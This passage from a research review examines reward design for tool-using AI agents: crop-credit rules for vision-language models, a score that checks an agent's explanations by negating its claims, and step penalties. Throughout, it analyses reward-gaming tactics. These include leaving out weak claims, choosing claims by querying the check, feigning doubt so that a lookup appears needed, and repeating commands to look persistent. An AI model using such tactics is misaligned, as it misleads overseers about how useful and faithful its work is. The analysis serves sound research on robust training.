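*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how each crop affects the answer. The trainer measures the model's probability of the right answer just before the crop, after the real crop, and after a random piece of the same image (averaged over three pieces). The crop counts as needed if the probability is higher after the real crop than before it, and as used if the probability is higher after the real crop than after the random pieces. The crop's value, q, is the smaller of these two gains.

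In one example, the question was whether a shopping cart was to the left or right of a dog. The probability of the right answer was 0.29 before the crop, 0.37 with random pieces and 0.85 with the real crop, so q was 0.48. In another example, the real crop raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.88, but random pieces raised it even higher, to 0.95. Any image would have helped the model commit to its answer, so the crop was needed but not used.

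If the final answer is right and q exceeds 0.05, the crop earns a bonus of 0.5 × (q − 0.05), which is 0.215 for the shopping cart. Bonuses total at most 0.7 per trajectory. The trainer subtracts 0.05 for each call that earns no bonus and credits the net total to the whole trajectory. An early crop that only helps the agent choose a better second crop therefore receives a 0.05 penalty but still shares in the reward for a right answer.

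Peng and colleagues also checked which crops other methods would reward, using a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. On V\*, 11.8% of the model's crops were both needed and used. The share was 14.7% among crops that passed the *FaithEyes* judge's test, and 21.0% with the judge from CodeV, which scores how well each crop shows the queried object. The comparison may be unfair to *FaithEyes*, whose own judge was trained to judge crops, but it supports the suspicion that a relevant crop is often unnecessary.

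The method works only for crops, because a crop can naturally be compared with a random piece of the image. For text searches, the random documents that Liang and colleagues used might serve as the comparison.

### Does the credit rule cause decorative calls?

Earlier evidence didn't show why visual agents make tool calls they don't use, because the agents differed in much more than their rewards. Peng and colleagues trained several versions from the same starting model, on the same questions and for the same number of updates, changing only the reward. The number of useful crops per question on V\* is the total number per question multiplied by the share that were both needed and used. The rest are useless by this test.

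| Reward | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Useful crops per question | Useless crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 65.0% | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| Outcome only | 68.9% | 0.33 | 1.51 |
| Full method, but testing only use | 69.4% | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| Full method, but testing only need | 71.3% | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Full method without the bonus | 70.0% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Full method without the cost | 73.1% | 1.39 | 1.31 |
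| Full method | 76.1% | 1.22 | 0.56 |

The model had learned to make the useless crops from supervised examples before outcome training, which removed about a third of them without adding useful ones. This counts against the hypothesis that outcome-only training makes unused calls more common. It fits the earlier argument that such training leaves an existing habit largely in place, though it may discourage calls that confuse the model.

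The full method nearly quadrupled the useful crops, so the choice of credit rule matters. The bonus contributed most to that increase, while the penalty did most to reduce useless crops. But none of these versions had a flat bonus for calling a tool, so the experiment doesn't test the most likely explanation for DeepEyes's habit. The *FaithEyes* ablation doesn't isolate the effect of a flat bonus either, because every version includes a tool reward.

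The table partly measures what the full method trains for, since the reward uses the same two tests. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem with a check based on accuracy, in which they stopped each model at its first crop on V\* and made it answer with or without the crop. Seeing the crop raised accuracy by 6.8 points for the full-method model and lowered it by 1.1 points for the outcome-only model. They trained each alternative version only once, but the full method's average accuracy varied by less than a point over three runs.

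### Testing an agent's explanation by negating its claims

An agent that optimizes against a test of usefulness might satisfy it without becoming more useful. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) examine this problem in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, using an agent that designs machine-learning pipelines. The agent chooses the data features, the model type and its settings, then explains its choices. A program divides the explanation into claims and tests them by doing the opposite. For example, if the agent says a feature is important, the program removes it, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy drops.

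The Rationale Consistency Score is the average drop in accuracy over all the claims, with increases counted as 0. The agent tries to maximize the pipeline's accuracy plus this score multiplied by a weight, λ. The agent's own parameters don't change. In most runs it proposes 16 to 19 pipelines and receives scores along the way, while a search algorithm recommends what type to try next. The experiment therefore tests search over a short run, which gives an agent fewer chances to find an exploit than reinforcement learning does.

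Lee and colleagues measure how strongly the score influences the search with a pressure ratio:

pressure ratio = average of (λ × score) / standard deviation of accuracy

If the score adds 0.001 on average and accuracy typically varies by 0.05 between proposals, the ratio is 0.02, so the score will rarely decide which pipeline wins. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee influence. Adding exactly 0.8 to every proposal would make the ratio large without changing the ranking, just as a history term doesn't change the average update in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how often the score changed which pipeline won.

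They look for four kinds of failure:

- No signal: the program can't measure anything, for example because it finds no claim to test. This happened at most 9.3% of the time on any of the six datasets.
- Too little weight: the score barely affects the search, so a lack of gaming proves nothing. In the original set-up, the pressure ratio was only 0.007 to 0.089, partly because a rule reduced the weight for less accurate pipelines.
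- Fewer claims: the agent raises the average by leaving out claims that would score poorly.
- Selected claims: the agent tests possible claims in advance and keeps those that pass.

On a dataset of product descriptions, including the score in the original set-up appeared to lower accuracy on held-out data from 79.4% to 67.5%, and the explanations also scored worse. Lee and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that such a check can backfire. But the pressure ratio there was 0.007, the lowest of the six, so the score's weight probably didn't cause such a large drop. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only three runs with the score and three without it.

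### Search did not discover shorter explanations

Suppose an explanation makes eight claims. Negating two of them causes a drop of 0.04 each, and negating the other six causes none, so the average drop is 0.01. If the agent leaves out those six, the average rises to 0.04, although the pipeline is the same and the explanation contains less information.

Lee and colleagues raised the weight λ in steps from 0 to 20 to see whether the search would find this trick. At the highest weight, the pressure ratio reached 63.7 on one dataset, and the score changed which pipeline won in 72% of runs. The number of claims showed no significant downward trend on any dataset. On credit-scoring data, it stayed between 10.6 and 12.2. Runs of up to 38 proposals with a different search algorithm gave the same result.

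The agent could shorten its explanations. When Lee and colleagues told it how the averaging worked and instructed it to make fewer claims, it cut the number by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. They think it didn't do this without instructions largely because the runs were short and the feedback didn't include the number of claims. The practical version of the score also weakens the incentive, because it often tests several claims about features together, so leaving one out may not change the result.

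Reinforcement learning could make explanations shorter without feedback about the number of claims. If shorter explanations happened to score higher, the updates would make them more likely. The result is therefore only weak evidence that such a score would be safe to use in training.

### Choosing claims by querying the check

In another experiment, the agent could test removing features up to four times before submitting each proposal. On the credit-scoring data, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanations' average score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the explanations had become more faithful.

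The held-out score also fell by about half on Madelon, an artificial dataset, where the number of claims dropped from 25.6 to 14.8 and the pass rate barely changed. It fell by about two thirds on the product descriptions, but the pass rate fell there too. The held-out score hardly changed on the other three datasets.

The declines on the credit data and Madelon may be partly due to the scoring program, which limits each drop to 0.02 when a pipeline uses ten or fewer features. With access to the check, all three winning pipelines on the credit data and two of three on Madelon were that small, but none of the comparison pipelines were. The limit doesn't affect the product descriptions, but the results there varied too much between runs to be clear. Variation between runs may also explain some of the declines, since Lee and colleagues found that repeating an identical set-up could change the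 held-out score by a factor of up to 2.7.

Selecting claims can help, since an agent that tests its beliefs and discards the false ones should give better explanations. But it may also keep claims that passed by luck on the data used for the check, which is why a held-out measurement matters.

### How averages and ratios encourage omission

A new item raises an average only if it scores above that average. In *FaithEyes*, an agent whose first crop was helpful already has the maximum tool reward. If a second crop would be helpful 60% of the time, taking it lowers the expected ratio of helpful crops from 1 to 0.8. At a weight of 0.2, this lowers the expected reward by 0.04, so the agent gains from the second crop only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 4 percentage points.

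The ratio therefore favours one safe call, and the trained agent averaged 0.8 to 0.9 calls per question on the three image sets. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of focused tool use. The agent might also be skipping useful second looks, but there is no obvious sign of harm, since it did slightly better on HR-Bench 8K than CodeV, which made 3.1 calls per question.

Summing the scores has the opposite problem of encouraging extra steps. The method of Peng and colleagues reduces both problems. It penalizes each crop that fails the test and, below the limit on bonuses, gives each successful crop a bonus regardless of the others, so the model avoids a 0.05 penalty by leaving out a useless crop but loses a bonus by leaving out a useful one. However, the method also penalizes a crop that confirms an answer the model is already sure of, and nobody has tested whether such checks help when the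 images are unfamiliar.

### Withholding an answer

An agent can also make a step look more necessary by doing worse without it. Suppose the museum agent has already found the birthplace and would have a 0.9 probability of being right if it answered now. Looking it up again wouldn't help, so under a text version of the needed-and-used reward, a second lookup would lower the reward by 0.05. But if the agent first writes that the evidence is unclear, its probability of being right might drop to 0.4. The second lookup would then restore it to 0.9, while a random page wouldn't. That would make q 0.5, and the lookup would earn 0.225 if the final answer was right, even though the agent already had the answer.

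This is the earlier cycle of writing a doubt and resolving it, since the agent earns credit when confidence rises but isn't penalized when it falls. Capping the total bonus at 0.7 limits how much the agent can earn this way but doesn't remove the incentive.

Yu and colleagues tried rewarding the causal importance of reasoning, but this has the same weakness because a model can raise the measure by delaying its answer. If a model would otherwise give its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout, reasoning that keeps the probability at 0.1 until just before the end raises causal importance from 0 to about 0.53. If the reward weighted causal importance and a right answer equally, the delay would earn about half as much as being right. Training would therefore favour reasoning that happened to discuss other candidate answers first.

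Withholding is still a theoretical concern, as nobody seems to have tested for it directly. Peng and colleagues leave open whether an agent would adapt to their test in longer training, but their results include an indirect check. When they made the models answer V\* questions before the first crop, the model trained with the full method got 78.5% right and the outcome-only model got 77.5%. Widespread withholding should have lowered the full-method model's score, so there is no sign of it after 188 updates.

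### Costs, penalties and a dominant outcome reward

A simpler approach is to subtract a small penalty from the reward for every step. With a penalty of 0.02, the museum agent's note would lower its reward by that amount, and the share of trajectories containing the note would fall from 90% to 10% in about 1,330 updates. The agent would keep the lookup, because raising the chance of success by 0.5 far outweighs the penalty. Nobody has to decide which steps are decorative, and the agent can't earn credit by persuading a judge.

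The penalty also discourages steps that raise the chance of success by less than 2 percentage points and steps that would help only after the agent learns to use them. Li and Shi found that a penalty per step slowed learning on a file-handling task with four stages, and they consider such penalties useful only for very long tasks.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can magnify a tiny penalty, just as it can magnify a tiny bonus for notes. Peng and colleagues avoid this by normalizing only the outcome. When they normalized the total reward instead, the agent's crops fell to 0.78 per question and its average accuracy fell to 64.5%, slightly below the starting model's. That version also lacked a lower limit on the standard deviation, so normalizing the total may not have caused the whole decline.

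Another option is to penalize specific bad steps without rewarding good ones. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, train coding agents with rewards for completing the stages of a plan, and a language model decides some of these rewards. They point out that an agent could keep rerunning the same test to look persistent in fixing a problem. A program therefore penalizes repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A penalized step gets a reward of −1 or less even if the task succeeds.

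This program only gives penalties, so an agent can't earn credit from it. But the program detects only the patterns that someone has listed. It would miss the museum note unless a rule covered it, and an agent could phrase the note differently every time.

Using a judge to find bad steps brings back the problem of the judge's own errors, and even a quite accurate judge can be a poor source of reward. Li and Shi had a small model criticize its own steps in a customer-service task. The model found every violation that a rule-based program found, and 94% of its alarms were correct. But when they turned its criticisms into penalties, the agent still averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Penalties from the program reduced violations to 0.38 per episode and gave an average success rate of 33%, apparently because only one of the three runs learned the task.

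A trainer can keep any step score small compared with the outcome reward. In Peng and colleagues' method, six calls can reduce the reward by at most 0.3 in total, so a right answer always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one never more than 0. *Lean4AgenticRL* limits the reward for a stage to 0.5, while success earns 1 and failure −1.

This prevents a wrong answer with impressive steps from outscoring a right one, but it doesn't prevent decorative steps, because the step score still determines how trajectories with the right answer rank against each other.

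It also does not guarantee that training will favour the most accurate behaviour. With the *FaithEyes* weights, an agent that is right 90% of the time without calling a tool earns an average reward of 0.90, while one that always makes one helpful crop but is right only 75% of the time earns 0.95. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the tool reward from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.8, the crops hardly became more relevant, but accuracy fell, most sharply on reasoning tasks.
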